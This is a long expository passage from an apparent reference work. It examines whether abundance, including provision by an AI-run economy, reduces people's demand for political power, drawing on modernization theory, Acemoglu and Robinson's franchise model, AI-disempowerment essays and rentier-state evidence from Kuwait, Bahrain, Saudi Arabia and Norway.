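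*d(i,t) = α·d(i,t−1) + γ·y(i,t−1) + μ(t) + δ(i) + u(i,t)*

Here *d* is the democracy score of country *i* in period *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *y* is the logarithm of its income per head. *μ* captures whatever affects all countries at once, and *u* is the unexplained remainder. The country fixed effect, *δ*, absorbs everything about a country that stays the same throughout, such as its colonial past. With *δ* in the equation, *γ* shows whether a country becomes more democratic when it becomes richer than its own past would suggest, rather than whether rich countries are more democratic than poor ones.

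In data at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2000, *γ* was 0.072 without the country effects. A country 10% richer than another would score about 0.007 higher five years later, and roughly 0.023 higher in the long run. With the country effects, *γ* fell to 0.010, with a standard error of 0.035. Estimates that used only income changes with outside causes, such as growth among trading partners, also showed no effect. In an earlier version, Acemoglu and colleagues (2005) reported that once they accounted for historical conditions, the link disappeared among former European colonies even without the country effects. Acemoglu and colleagues' *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* extended the criticism to Przeworski and Limongi's claim that wealth preserves democracy.

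The estimate of 0.010 is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.08, which includes both zero and the original 0.072. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* makes a stronger objection, arguing that this method is bound to produce insignificant income effects and that a small change to it reveals a strong effect. Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012), in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, found significant effects that differed between former colonies and other countries. In their 2014 published version, income had a negative effect in the former colonies and a positive one elsewhere, so an average near zero could conceal both.

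Inglehart's supporters can also argue that five years is far too short for values that change as generations replace one another. The original study also found no effect over intervals of ten and twenty years, which weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, since four decades span few generations.

These studies all measure what governments are like, but the view is about what people want. A prosperous population could strongly want a say and still be unable to influence its rulers. So the lack of an income effect refutes the claim that wealth reliably produces democracy, but leaves open whether wealth raises the demand for it. Welzel offers some evidence that demand matters. In the 1970s and 1980s, countries including Argentina, Chile, Czechoslovakia and East Germany had governments far more autocratic than their people's values would predict, and all of them later became democratic.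 But Czechoslovakia and East Germany did so when the Soviet Union stopped propping up their rulers, and Welzel acknowledges that scholars still dispute whether values shape regimes or the reverse.

### Recent opinion in comfortable countries

The political scientists Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk argued in 2016 that citizens of established democracies, especially young ones, were losing their attachment to democracy. Welzel replied with World Values Survey data showing that, between the mid-1990s and 2017 to 2020, support for democracy fell in 15 countries and rose in 27, while the average stayed at 75%. *Why the Future Is (Still) Democratic* likewise finds no global decline across generations.

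Welzel himself says that such support means less than it seems to. Well over half of respondents worldwide accept that democracy means that people obey their rulers. He also found growing support in mature Western democracies for a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections, though not among people with strong emancipative values. Decades of comfort have evidently not made everyone in these countries want decisions to be shared.

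*World Values Survey* (2026), from the Greek research organisation diaNEOsis, reports early results from the survey's eighth wave, which is still under way. The organisation interviewed 1,200 people in Greece in spring 2025. When they chose two national priorities for the next decade, 76.3% named economic growth and 53.3% named more control for citizens over their workplaces and communities. In another question, 77.4% chose the fight against price rises. People can evidently worry about prices and want more control at the same time, so they can want a say before their material needs are met.

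But 59.3% of the Greeks felt that the political system gave people like them little or no say, and 25.5% liked the idea of technocrats making decisions instead of the government, up 5.4 points from 2017. Approval of a leader free of parliamentary or electoral control had nearly doubled to 17.7%. Some of those who feel shut out may prefer competent rule to a larger say, and the AI-run administration in the example would obviously appeal to them. Greece's economy is too troubled, though, to show the effects of abundance.

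### Security that comes without schooling

As postwar Europeans became secure, they also spent more years in school and moved into skilled jobs. AI-funded provision could make people secure without the added schooling or skilled jobs, and the two versions of the theory would then make different predictions.

Inglehart thinks the decisive factor is the feeling that one can take survival for granted. He counts the welfare state among the sources of that feeling, so a guaranteed payment should raise the demand for a say as much as a salary does. Sweden, with one of the world's most generous welfare states, had five postmaterialists for every materialist in his data, but Swedes were also highly educated and most had jobs. Surveys also show that in countries where people emphasise self-expression, fewer of them think the government should ensure that everyone is provided for. Wanting provision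 differs from receiving it, but this finding does not suggest that people who look to the state for their living would be unusually eager to direct it.

Welzel's mechanism depends more on competence. He argues that schooling, information and wider opportunities teach people to plan for themselves, after which they no longer want anyone to tell them what to think or do. Provision alone would not teach people to plan, least of all if an AI system did the planning. His data can't separate provision from competence, because the index of resources in Welzel (2020), *Democratic Horizons*, combines income per head with years of schooling and fertility. Duch and Taylor's findings favour education. Jobs may matter too, because people learn to run meetings and argue a case at work. Oil states are the obvious place to look for wealth without a matching growth in skilled employment.

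A society with abundant resources could still educate its children well, and AI tutors might make that cheaper. The theory would then predict a generation that demands a say in government, even if none of its members ever had a job. But if an administration could cut their payment at will, they might never feel secure, and by Inglehart's reasoning they would then care more about the payment than about a say in government.

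## The view that bargaining power decides, whatever people want

The first two views make opposite claims about how comfort affects what people want. A third view holds that these wants matter very little, because rulers share wealth and power with people they need or fear. A population they neither need nor fear can strongly want a say and still not get one.

This view is about what demands achieve, so it doesn't predict whether people will make them. Still, people who see that demands get nowhere may stop making them out of resignation. But seeing that their comfort depends on somebody else's goodwill gives people a reason to want power, even if they have no complaint about the comfort.

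### Need and fear

The Intelligence Curse, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that states and companies care about ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits, or can affect who stays in power by voting or threatening the regime. Silicon Valley firms, for example, gave their programmers free meals and did their laundry without any threat of a riot, because the programmers made them a lot of money and could leave for a competitor.

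AI that replaced workers would end the financial reason for looking after people. The series takes its name from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be worse, because an oil field needs some workers and eventually runs dry. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine put oil's share at about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They would take it as a sign that the curse had set in if AI companies came to supply as large a share elsewhere.

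Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion with less emphasis on selfishness. They distinguish the explicit ways people influence a government, mainly elections, from the implicit pressure from the government's need for willing taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. They think the implicit pressure may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

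The historical examples behind this view mostly concern work and war. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for labour, taxes and military service. States that needed an educated workforce built schools, and those that needed a motivated mass army had a reason to extend political rights. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) illustrates how such dependence can end with the example of the samurai, expert swordsmen who lost their place in Japanese society once conscripted peasants had rifles and artillery.

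A state with advanced AI could tax AI companies instead of wages, and its police could consist largely of machines that never refuse an order. Paying people generously would not restore their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state funded by its citizens' taxes depends on them, and that this dependence reverses when citizens live on state payments. Monthly payments would make people comfortable, but the government could take them away. Carvalho adds that elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

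Drago and Laine expect most people to become poor, or at best to live on charity, whereas people stay comfortable in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If Drago and Laine are right, comfort without power would not last long enough for many people to settle for it.

One reason to doubt their forecast is that a ruler may one day be able to keep a whole population in comfort on, say, 1% of output, and would give up little by doing so. Drago and Laine reply that powerful people and organisations can find uses for almost any amount of wealth, from controlling territory to colonising Mars. That is plausible for states in an arms race, but much less obvious for a company's owners who already have more than they can spend.

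### Why people ask for votes as well as money

In nineteenth-century Britain the rich gave many of the poor the vote, and with it a lasting influence over taxes, instead of trying to pay them to keep quiet. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain this as a problem of credibility. The rich will pay while they fear a revolution, but once the fear passes, nothing stops them from ending the payments. The poor know this, so an offer of money may not be enough to prevent a revolution. The vote lets them keep claiming a share after the danger has passed.

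In the paper's model, a rich elite rules over a poor majority that can overthrow it. In some periods a revolution would destroy everything worth taking, so nobody attempts one. In any given period, however, there is a probability *q* that conditions favour revolution. It would then succeed for certain, though it would still destroy part of the country's capital. The elite can respond by handing over money for as long as the danger lasts, or by extending the franchise, after which the poor set the tax rate for good. Simplifying the paper's notation, money alone prevents a revolution if

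*y + T × [1 − β(1 − q)] ≥ R*

where the letters have these meanings:

- *y* is a poor person's income per period without any transfer.
- *T* is the largest net transfer the elite can make to that person in one period.
- *R* is what that person would receive per period after a revolution.
- *β* is the weight people give to the next period compared with the present one, between 0 and 1.
- *q* is the probability that conditions favour revolution in any later period.

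Suppose that *y* is 10, *T* is 10, *R* is 16 and *β* is 0.9. With the vote, a poor person receives 20 in every period, which is more than 16, and has no reason to revolt. Without it, transfers come only in dangerous periods. If *q* is 0.2, these transfers are worth only 28% as much as permanent ones. The poor person's total is then 10 + 2.8 = 12.8, which is less than 16, so the elite has to extend the franchise. If *q* is 0.8, the total is 18.2, and transfers are enough to prevent a revolt without the vote. The elite has to extend the franchise when *q* is below about 0.56.

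Oddly, then, people who are a constant danger get money without power, while people who are rarely dangerous get the vote when they do pose a threat. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy. All German men over 25 could vote after 1870, but, like the woman in the example, they decided rather little by voting, because parliament could not appoint ministers.

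Britain's prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831 that his reform was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park in July 1866 preceded the Reform Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927, though the First World War contributed a good deal to the rise. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) reports that Aidt and Jensen (2014) found a link between the threat of revolution and franchise extensions across Europe from 1820 to 1938.

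Ova also offers a reason why such threats pass. In Ova's model, people take part in a revolution only after a sharp fall in living standards, and they gradually get used to the fall, so the opportunity for revolution lasts roughly four to nine years. The range is calculated from estimates of how fast people adapt, not from a count of actual revolutions. If the model is even roughly right, a government that never lets living standards fall sharply has little to fear from revolution.

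The threat of revolution can't fully explain why governments extended the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also played a part, especially in women's suffrage. Women's suffrage is hard to reconcile with the claim that a demand without leverage achieves nothing, because few governments feared that women would overthrow them. But governments had needed women's labour during the First World War, so leverage may have helped women too.

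The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* raises a different difficulty for the model, because later research indicates that states lacked the administrative means to redistribute through taxes before they extended the franchise. If so, they may not have had the choice between money and votes that the model assumes. The objection would be weaker for a modern state, which already has a tax office and a payments system.

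The threshold for *q* also calls for caution, because people who expect the elite to concede the vote at the next crisis might take the money in this one and wait. Acemoglu and Robinson posted a correction to the paper in 2018, which is the place to start for the exact conditions.

The original model assumes that nobody can withdraw the vote once people have it. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) drops this assumption. Because democracy redistributes wealth, it gives the rich a motive for a coup, and very unequal countries may swing between democracy and dictatorship. A vote is harder to take back than a payment, but people may still need bargaining power to keep it.

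Rulers can also make a concession more durable by handing over property instead of income. The rulers of South Korea and Taiwan did this because they feared communism. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland under a 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Acemoglu and Robinson note that both countries became relatively equal and did not democratise until much later. People with secure property may feel less need for political guarantees, which would matter if an AI-run economy gave everyone shares instead of a monthly payment.

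This argument holds even if no one is hungry. If *y*, *T* and *R* all become a hundred times larger, the comparison comes out the same. The woman in the example may have no wish to run anything and may be delighted with her payment, yet still want a veto over anyone who could cut it. Her demand would be closer to a pensioner's insistence that the law protect her pension from inflation than to the demands of the students of May 1968.

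### A revolt in numbers

The example below is this reference's own simplification of Acemoglu and Robinson's model. It leaves out the future and adds the risk of defeat. Output per person is *Y*, and citizens receive 30% of it. A revolt succeeds with probability 0.5. If it succeeds, the citizens' share rises to 90%, and if it fails, each citizen gets 1 unit, however rich the country is. Citizens value income logarithmically, so doubling a small income is worth as much to them as doubling a large one.

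When *Y* is 10, accepting the arrangement is worth ln 3 = 1.10. A revolt is worth 0.5 × ln 9 + 0.5 × ln 1, which is also 1.10, so citizens are indifferent. When *Y* is 100, accepting is worth 3.40 and a revolt is worth 2.25, so they don't revolt. The other rows of the table use different assumptions about what a failed revolt leaves people with, or how they value income.

| What failure leaves | How people value income | *Y* | Accepting 30% | Revolting | Choice |
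|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | Logarithmically | 10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | Indifferent |
| 1 unit | Logarithmically | 100 | 3.40 | 2.25 | Peace |
| 10% of *Y* | Logarithmically | 10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | Indifferent |
| 10% of *Y* | Logarithmically | 100 | 3.40 | 3.40 | Indifferent |
| 1 unit | Linearly | 10 | 3 | 5 | Revolt |
| 1 unit | Linearly | 100 | 30 | 45.5 | Revolt |

Abundance prevents revolt only in the second row, where people have a lot to lose and defeat would make them destitute. If defeat instead leaves them with 10% of output, citizens are indifferent between revolting and staying loyal at every level of *Y*. A defeated rebel in the rich country then has 10 units, over three times what a loyal citizen has in the poor one. If people value each extra unit equally, they revolt in both fixed-loss cases. Whether wealth pacifies people therefore depends on how the state punishes rebels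 and how much people dislike risk.

When defeat means destitution, a ruler who pays citizens just enough to prevent a revolt can let their share of output shrink as the country gets richer. When output *Y* is 10, the ruler has to pay 3 units, or 30%. When *Y* is 1,000, the ruler has to pay 30 units, or 3%. A revolt is as likely to succeed as before, so the share falls only because citizens have more to lose.

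New weapons and surveillance could reduce that likelihood. The Intelligence Curse expects advanced AI to let governments detect nearly all serious threats, and cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless. Suppose a failed uprising leaves people with 10% of *Y*, they value income logarithmically, and the chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The payment needed to keep the peace then falls from 30% of output to about 12%, however rich the country is. A citizen who receives 30% today and sees such weapons coming has good reason to ask for a binding guarantee now.

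The example treats the population as one person, but a real citizen can stay at home and let others take the risks. Acemoglu and Robinson avoid this problem by assuming that rebels can exclude anyone who stayed at home from the spoils. Revolt is also an extreme form of leverage. Strikes and elections are far less dangerous, so a population that has lost them may accept much mistreatment before it considers revolt.

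### Whether redistribution would continue

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people would share in the wealth even when nobody needs their labour. The three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible. They point out that developed countries spent less than 10% of GDP on social programmes in the early twentieth century and now spend 15% to 35%. Much of this goes to people who work little or not at all, such as pensioners and disabled people. They infer that a far richer world would spend even more. They also doubt that the rich could prevent it, because if the rich had that much power, they would presumably have abolished progressive income tax long ago.

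Social spending on pensioners counts against a crude version of the leverage view, since few employers need them. But pensioners vote, many have children in work, and most workers expect to retire. Social spending also grew during a century in which governments needed mass labour and, for part of it, mass armies, so the leverage view would have predicted the same rise. Extending the trend to a world without paid work means assuming that growing wealth or elections would have raised spending even if governments had not needed those workers and soldiers.

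Their other example is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce. Qatari citizens receive minimum pensions worth over $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. After full automation, all of humanity would be in the citizens' position, with AI systems and robots in place of the migrants. Barnett and colleagues do not discuss the citizens' political position. A hereditary emir rules Qatar, so the comparison suggests that people would live comfortably, but not that they would have political influence. Qatar is also an awkward example because it is not a democracy, and they limit their claim that the risk of destitution is small to citizens of high-income democracies.

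Goldstein and Salib gave a more political reply in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026). They accept Acemoglu and Robinson's account of democracy as a commitment to redistribute, and argue that the commitment would survive advanced AI because voters do not want to starve and, if AI displaced most workers, a majority would demand redistribution. They also draw on selectorate theory, which explains a leader's choices by how many supporters the leader needs to stay in power. A dictator can win over a few generals with private favours, but an elected leader needs so many supporters that public goods such as schools and roads are the cheapest way to keep them. Goldstein and Salib argue that even if one company owned all AI labour, elected politicians could easily expropriate it and share out the proceeds.

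The reply holds only if elections still decide who controls the state and the state can control the company. If the company's systems also ran the police, the army and the tax office, expropriating it would be hard.

Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with rentier states. They note that Hazem Beblawi, an economist who helped develop that concept, applied it only to states that live on income from abroad and need few people to collect it. An AI economy would produce its wealth at home, and the state would rely on taxes from the owners of AI systems. If the owners shut down production or refused to pay, the state would lose revenue, much as it does when workers strike.

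This leverage is real, but only owners have it, and the woman in the example owns no AI systems. Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution would itself spread ownership more widely. That may be so, but it assumes people already have enough influence to obtain the redistribution. Their case is much stronger if cheap AI systems do most valuable work and ordinary people own them. It is weaker if the government owns a single dominant system, because the government would then have its own income, as Gulf governments do. They cite Norway as evidence that a state can control a large resource and still answer to voters.

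They doubt that the risk of revolution would fall to zero. New technology might put powerful weapons within ordinary citizens' reach, and AI agents with their own goals might come into conflict with rulers and press for a share of the wealth. Neither possibility is much comfort to the woman. Cheap weapons of mass destruction would give the state a strong reason to watch everybody, and AI agents that forced a ruler to share might get a share only for themselves.

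Goldstein and Salib acknowledge one serious threat to elections. If AI systems could vote, anyone with enough computing power could decide an election by creating loyal voters. They suggest denying the vote to systems that merely do a particular person's bidding, and limiting the total weight of AI votes.

*The Intelligence Curse* agrees with them that democracy matters, and calls it a likely precondition for escaping the curse. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it discovered oil. They disagree about whether elections would still restrain a government that no longer needed its voters' work, taxes or military service. If elections might not, people would do better to secure guarantees while they still have leverage. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the same point in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, arguing that governments should tax the use of AI while they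 still have an incentive to do so. But a tax is an ordinary law, and a later government could repeal it if it had nobody to fear.

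## What the history of oil states shows

For decades, the monarchies of the Persian Gulf have needed little tax or work from their citizens. They sell oil and gas abroad, hire foreigners for most of the labour, and give citizens state jobs, cheap fuel and free medical care. If providing for people makes them less likely to demand a say in government, the effect should be visible there. Scholars of the Middle East have argued since 1970 that it is, a view known as rentier state theory.

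### Who earns the money and who receives it

The economist Hossein Mahdavy began rentier state theory with an essay on Iran. He defined rentier states by their external rents, which are payments that foreign people, companies or governments make directly to the state. According to Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Mahdavy wrote only briefly about politics. He thought that a government with such an income could grow without taxing anyone, which left it independent of its citizens and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. So the theory included coercion from the start, although people who cite it often remember only the bribes. Nine years after the essay appeared, Iranians overthrew the Shah, at the end of a decade in which oil had made his government far richer.

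Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, gave the fullest early definition of a rentier state. Rent dominates its economy and comes from abroad, only a few people help to generate it, and the government is its main recipient. In the Arab oil states of the time, oil supplied more than 90% of government revenue but employed no more than 2% to 3% of the labour force. Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book on the subject with Beblawi, called such states allocation states because their main task is to hand out money.

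Oil states handed out their wealth in some odd ways, which made citizenship a source of income. In the early 1950s Kuwait's ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, had the state buy land from leading families at prices that bore little relation to its market value. Citizens could expect a government job, and many civil servants thought their main duty was to be in the office during working hours. Foreigners who wanted to run a business often needed a local sponsor, who lent his name in return for a share of the proceeds. When the Kuwaiti government allotted every citizen the right to buy shares in new companies, people who didn't want the shares sold that right.

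Beblawi inferred that because Gulf citizens paid virtually no taxes, they were "far less demanding in terms of political participation". The inference rests on European history, in which rulers who needed taxes had to give taxpayers a say. He offered no evidence of what Gulf citizens wanted. People who pay no tax can still care how a government spends the money, especially if they regard the oil as theirs.

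### Three ways oil could protect a ruler

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) separated three explanations that earlier writers had often conflated. In the rentier effect, low taxes and generous spending relieve the pressure for accountability. In the repression effect, citizens may want democracy as much as people elsewhere do, but oil money pays for the police and soldiers who stop them. The Republic of Congo, for instance, used an oil boom in the 1990s to build up its army and train a presidential guard. In the modernisation effect, oil makes a country rich without the schooling and skilled jobs that, in Inglehart's theory, lead people to demand a say.

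Of the effects Ross describes, only the rentier effect involves pacification, and only in part. It also includes what he calls group formation, in which a government uses its money to keep independent organisations from developing. The political scientist Kiren Chaudhry thought that Middle Eastern governments did this deliberately in the 1970s, but Ruth First, who studied Libya, found no consistent policy of the kind there. Whether or not it is deliberate, a merchant whose guild has disappeared may want influence as much as before but lacks the means to ask for it, so his silence does not show that he is content.

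John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, also criticized the tax argument. He found that heavy taxation in the region had produced revolts, particularly in the countryside, but little pressure for democracy. But Laurie Brand found that Jordanians pressed harder for representation after foreign aid and money from workers abroad fell in the 1980s. Ross found at least limited support for all three effects, which is plausible but does little to show how much of the political quiet was due to money.

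### The dispute over the numbers

Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Leaving out some controls, his equation was:

*R(t) = a + b·Oil(t−5) + c·ln Income(t−5) + d·R(t−5) + other terms*

*R* is a country's democracy score from 0 to 10, *Oil* is its fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, and *Income* is income per head. The other terms cover mineral exports, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the year. He estimated *b* at −0.0346, with a standard error of 0.0051. Kuwait's fuel exports were about 46% of its GDP in 1995, so the equation predicts a score about 1.6 points lower than for an otherwise similar country with no fuel exports.

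But it is strange to compare Kuwait with an equally rich country that has no oil, because Kuwait without oil would be much poorer, as Michael Herb objected in 2005. With Ross's estimate of 0.922 for *c*, an oil industry that made Kuwait 5.6 times richer than it would otherwise have been would raise its predicted score by 1.6 points, cancelling the loss. Herb estimated what countries would have earned without their rents and found no consistent evidence that rents made them less democratic on balance.

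Ross compares people who live on rent with people who earn a similar income, while Herb compares them with the poorer people they might have been without it. If provision pacified people strongly enough to outweigh all the other effects of wealth, Herb should have found that effect.

Benjamin Smith (2004) studied 107 developing countries between 1960 and 1999 and found that oil-rich regimes lasted longer and faced fewer protests and civil wars, even after he accounted for repression. This is the best statistical evidence for pacification, because protest is something citizens do, whereas a democracy score describes their government. It still isn't conclusive, since measures of repression can miss states so feared that they seldom have to use force. Smith also found more protest in the most oil-dependent states when oil prices slumped, though their regimes were no more likely to fall.

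Morrison (2009), in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, asked whether oil was special. He combined oil income with foreign aid, borrowing and all other money that governments can spend without taxing. On average, this money covered 27% of government spending between 1973 and 2001. In his main analysis, of 104 countries, he found that it stabilised both dictatorships and democracies. When it fell from the 75th percentile to the median, the probability of a change of regime rose by 30% in a fairly firm dictatorship and 125% in a fairly firm democracy.

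He argues that dictators fear the poor and spend the money on them, while democratic governments fear a coup by the rich and tax them less. Consistent with this, an extra dollar of non-tax revenue per head in dictatorships was associated with about 38 cents more social spending per head in the long run (a coefficient of 0.2095 divided by an adjustment rate of 0.5545). In democracies, it was associated with about 28 cents less revenue from taxes on income and profits.

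The 38 cents is the closest these studies come to measuring what governments spend to keep people quiet, but Morrison did not observe whether the recipients became quieter. When he split non-tax revenue into its parts, foreign aid had a statistically significant lasting link with social spending in dictatorships, but the part that includes the income of state oil companies did not. He could not show that the parts differed from one another, so this result is a reason for caution about oil in particular but does not refute his argument.

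Scholars dispute the relation between oil and autocracy. Ross acknowledged in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant once he added country fixed effects, as had happened with income in the study by Acemoglu and colleagues. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to compare countries with their own past, and found no sign that reliance on oil and minerals had made them more autocratic over the long run.

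In *The big oil change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and conceded that this might be right for the period before the 1970s. Foreign companies had taken much of the profit until governments in developing countries captured it during that decade, and from about 1980 they find a pronounced curse. Lall later used a better method for handling missing data and also found the negative relationship, but only for the period after the nationalisations. This timing fits rentier theory rather well, because oil that enriches a foreign company gives a ruler little to hand out.

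But it fits the repression effect equally well. And the pattern after 1980 is much less general than the word "curse" implies. Smith and Waldner find that oil producers in Latin America became democratic and those in the Middle East stayed autocratic, while in Africa and Southeast Asia some democratised and others did not. Indonesia and Mexico, both long-standing dictatorships with a lot of oil, democratised at the end of the twentieth century. They place any political curse overwhelmingly among the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula.

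Even there they suspect survivorship bias. Small sheikhdoms without oil or a foreign protector were liable to disappear into larger neighbours, and a state that no longer exists can't appear in the data as a poor autocracy. The sheikhdoms that did survive were rich and autocratic, which makes it look as if wealth had kept them autocratic. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they find no evidence of a political resource curse. (This is the same Smith who had found in 2004 that oil prolonged regimes, so he was partly revising his own field's reading of his results.)

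The statistics therefore support a modest claim about stability, but they give very little support to a general law that providing for people removes their wish for power. Such a law should have held in Mexico, and it did not. The Gulf is harder to reconcile with this conclusion, though it contains more open disagreement than its democracy scores suggest.

### Kuwait's comfortable opposition

In 1938, eight years before Kuwait first shipped oil, merchants pressed its ruler into accepting an elected council, which he dissolved within months. The rulers had relied on merchants for revenue before oil, and the government became less accountable to them afterwards, as Jill Crystal found in a study that Ross cites. So far this is what the bargaining view predicts.

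Kuwaitis kept demanding a say in government after they had lost their leverage over the ruler. The 1962 constitution created an elected assembly that could question ministers and remove them individually, and its members used these powers freely. Successive emirs suspended the assembly from 1976 to 1981 and again from 1986 to 1992. In 1989 and 1990 Kuwaitis gathered in private houses to campaign for its return, though most of them had a secure income. In October 1990, when the Iraqi invasion had driven the emir into exile and he badly needed the support of his people and of foreign governments, he promised to restore it. Kuwaitis elected a new assembly in 1992. Material comfort had not ended their demand for a parliament, though the invasion did much to bring the assembly back.

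The clearest evidence against pacification comes from Kuwait in 2011 and 2012. In January 2011 the emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and more than a year of free staple foods. That November, protesters who wanted the prime minister to resign over alleged corruption forced their way into parliament. He resigned within two weeks. In October 2012, after the emir changed the voting rules by decree, tens of thousands of people marched against the change in a country with little more than a million citizens. If material abundance pacified demands for control, people would not have contested offices and votes after provision increased.

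Defenders of the view that abundance pacifies demands for control can point out that Kuwaiti politicians also used parliament to get more state benefits. Members pressed for higher public pay and wanted the state to take over citizens' consumer debts, so some of what looks like a demand for control was a demand for money by political means. That reading doesn't explain a march about electoral rules very well, but it suggests that comfortable people may value a parliament partly because it protects their comfort.

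In May 2024 Kuwait's emir, Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved the assembly a few weeks after an election and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. He and his ministers took over its powers, and in March 2025 they decreed a law on public borrowing that parliament had held up for years. The government also revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti through marriage. This is a powerful sanction because people's claim to state benefits depends on their citizenship.

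In its first year, the suspension of parliament drew no protests comparable to the marches of 2012. Many Kuwaitis were tired of quarrels between ministers and members of parliament, and some blamed the assembly for the country's slow development compared with Dubai or Saudi Arabia. But prosecutors also pursued former members who criticised the emir, so the quiet does not show how many people welcomed the change and how many thought it safer to say nothing.

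### Grievances that money missed or made

Bahrain's king tried a similar gift in February 2011, offering each family 1,000 dinars (about $2,650) three days before a planned protest. The offer had no visible effect on the protests. Crowds occupied the Pearl Roundabout in the capital, and one march later that month may have drawn more than 100,000 people in a country with under 600,000 citizens. Most protesters were Shia Muslims, who form a majority of citizens but live under a Sunni royal family. Many wanted an elected government and an end to discrimination in housing and state employment. In March, Saudi and Emirati forces entered the country and the government crushed the protests. The king later appointed an inquiry, which documented deaths and torture.

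Non-tax revenue covered an average of 77% of the Bahraini government's spending in Morrison's data, one of the highest shares anywhere. Bahrain still had less oil money per citizen than Kuwait or Qatar, so someone could argue that the king paid too little. But his cash payment did not change who could join the army or lead a ministry, and grievances about rank and exclusion can persist at any level of income.

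Provision can even create opposition. Okruhlik (1999), in *Rentier Wealth, Unruly Law, and the Rise of Opposition*, found several examples in Saudi Arabia, where most people had become much better off. The royal family favoured the Najd, its home region in the centre of the country, and moved banks and embassies there from the Hejaz in the west. Hejazi merchants responded by reasserting their regional identity. In the Najd, government money created a class of businessmen and a class of officials, with many family ties between them. When oil prices fell and the government tried to restructure the economy, the two groups resisted together.

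Religious education was the most awkward case for the royal family, which kept paying for Islamic universities during the slump of the 1980s, hoping to strengthen its legitimacy while cutting almost everything else. By the early 1990s a quarter of university students attended religious institutions. Okruhlik describes these as the nucleus of early opposition to the family, whose critics now had libraries, computers and fax machines provided by the state.

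Shia towns in the Eastern Province had the opposite experience. Their residents worked in the oil industry but had few schools and hospitals, and the towns received development money only after the riots of 1979 and 1980. Okruhlik argues that how rulers spend money explains opposition better than how much they have. She thinks the boom produced "temporary complacency" at most, and that citizens came to regard benefits as a right. Benefits regarded this way seldom make people grateful to their government.

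Her evidence shows that grievances persisted despite prosperity, but she was looking for opposition, so it is unsurprising that she found it. We can't tell from her evidence how many Saudis would have accepted royal rule if they had received a fair share of the money. A uniform payment to everyone would remove some of the favouritism she describes.

In 2011 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $37 billion of benefits in February and a further $93 billion in March, including housing, unemployment payments and higher public wages. No other monarchy could match this spending. Thousands of Saudis had signed petitions for an elected parliament, but very few people demonstrated outside the Shia areas. The spending may have discouraged protest, but these events alone don't show that it did.

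Between the two announcements, however, the interior ministry banned all demonstrations and senior clerics declared protest un-Islamic. Police filled central Riyadh on the day activists had chosen for a mass protest. Khaled al-Johani, a teacher who turned up anyway and told BBC reporters that he wanted freedom, spent more than a year in prison. The March package also paid for 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police. Because a single royal decree increased both provision and repression, nobody can separate their effects.

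### Norway

Norway's fuel exports were worth about 13% of its GDP in 1995, a larger share than Iran's in the last year for which Ross had Iranian figures. Norway stayed fully democratic, although Ross's equation would lower its democracy score by about half a point. It had parliamentary government by 1884 and votes for all adults by 1913, decades before companies found its first big oil field in 1969.

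Norwegians didn't lose interest in elections either. Turnout in parliamentary elections fell from about 84% in 1969 to about 77% in 2021, a smaller decline than in several countries without oil. Norwegians also decided collectively to save most of the oil money. The state puts it in a fund that invests abroad, and parliament adopted a guideline that limits annual spending from the fund to its expected return.

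Norway is a good counterexample to the claim that oil money by itself corrupts a democracy. It is a weak counterexample to the claim that providing for people pacifies them when they have no other role, because most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay substantial taxes, so the government still needs them. By Beblawi's definition, Norway is not a rentier state, because most of its people take part in producing its wealth.

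### When the benefits shrank

After oil prices collapsed in 2014, Gulf governments raised fuel prices and introduced taxes. This was a rough version of the test described earlier, in which contented people protest to get their benefits back, while frightened people mostly keep their anger private.

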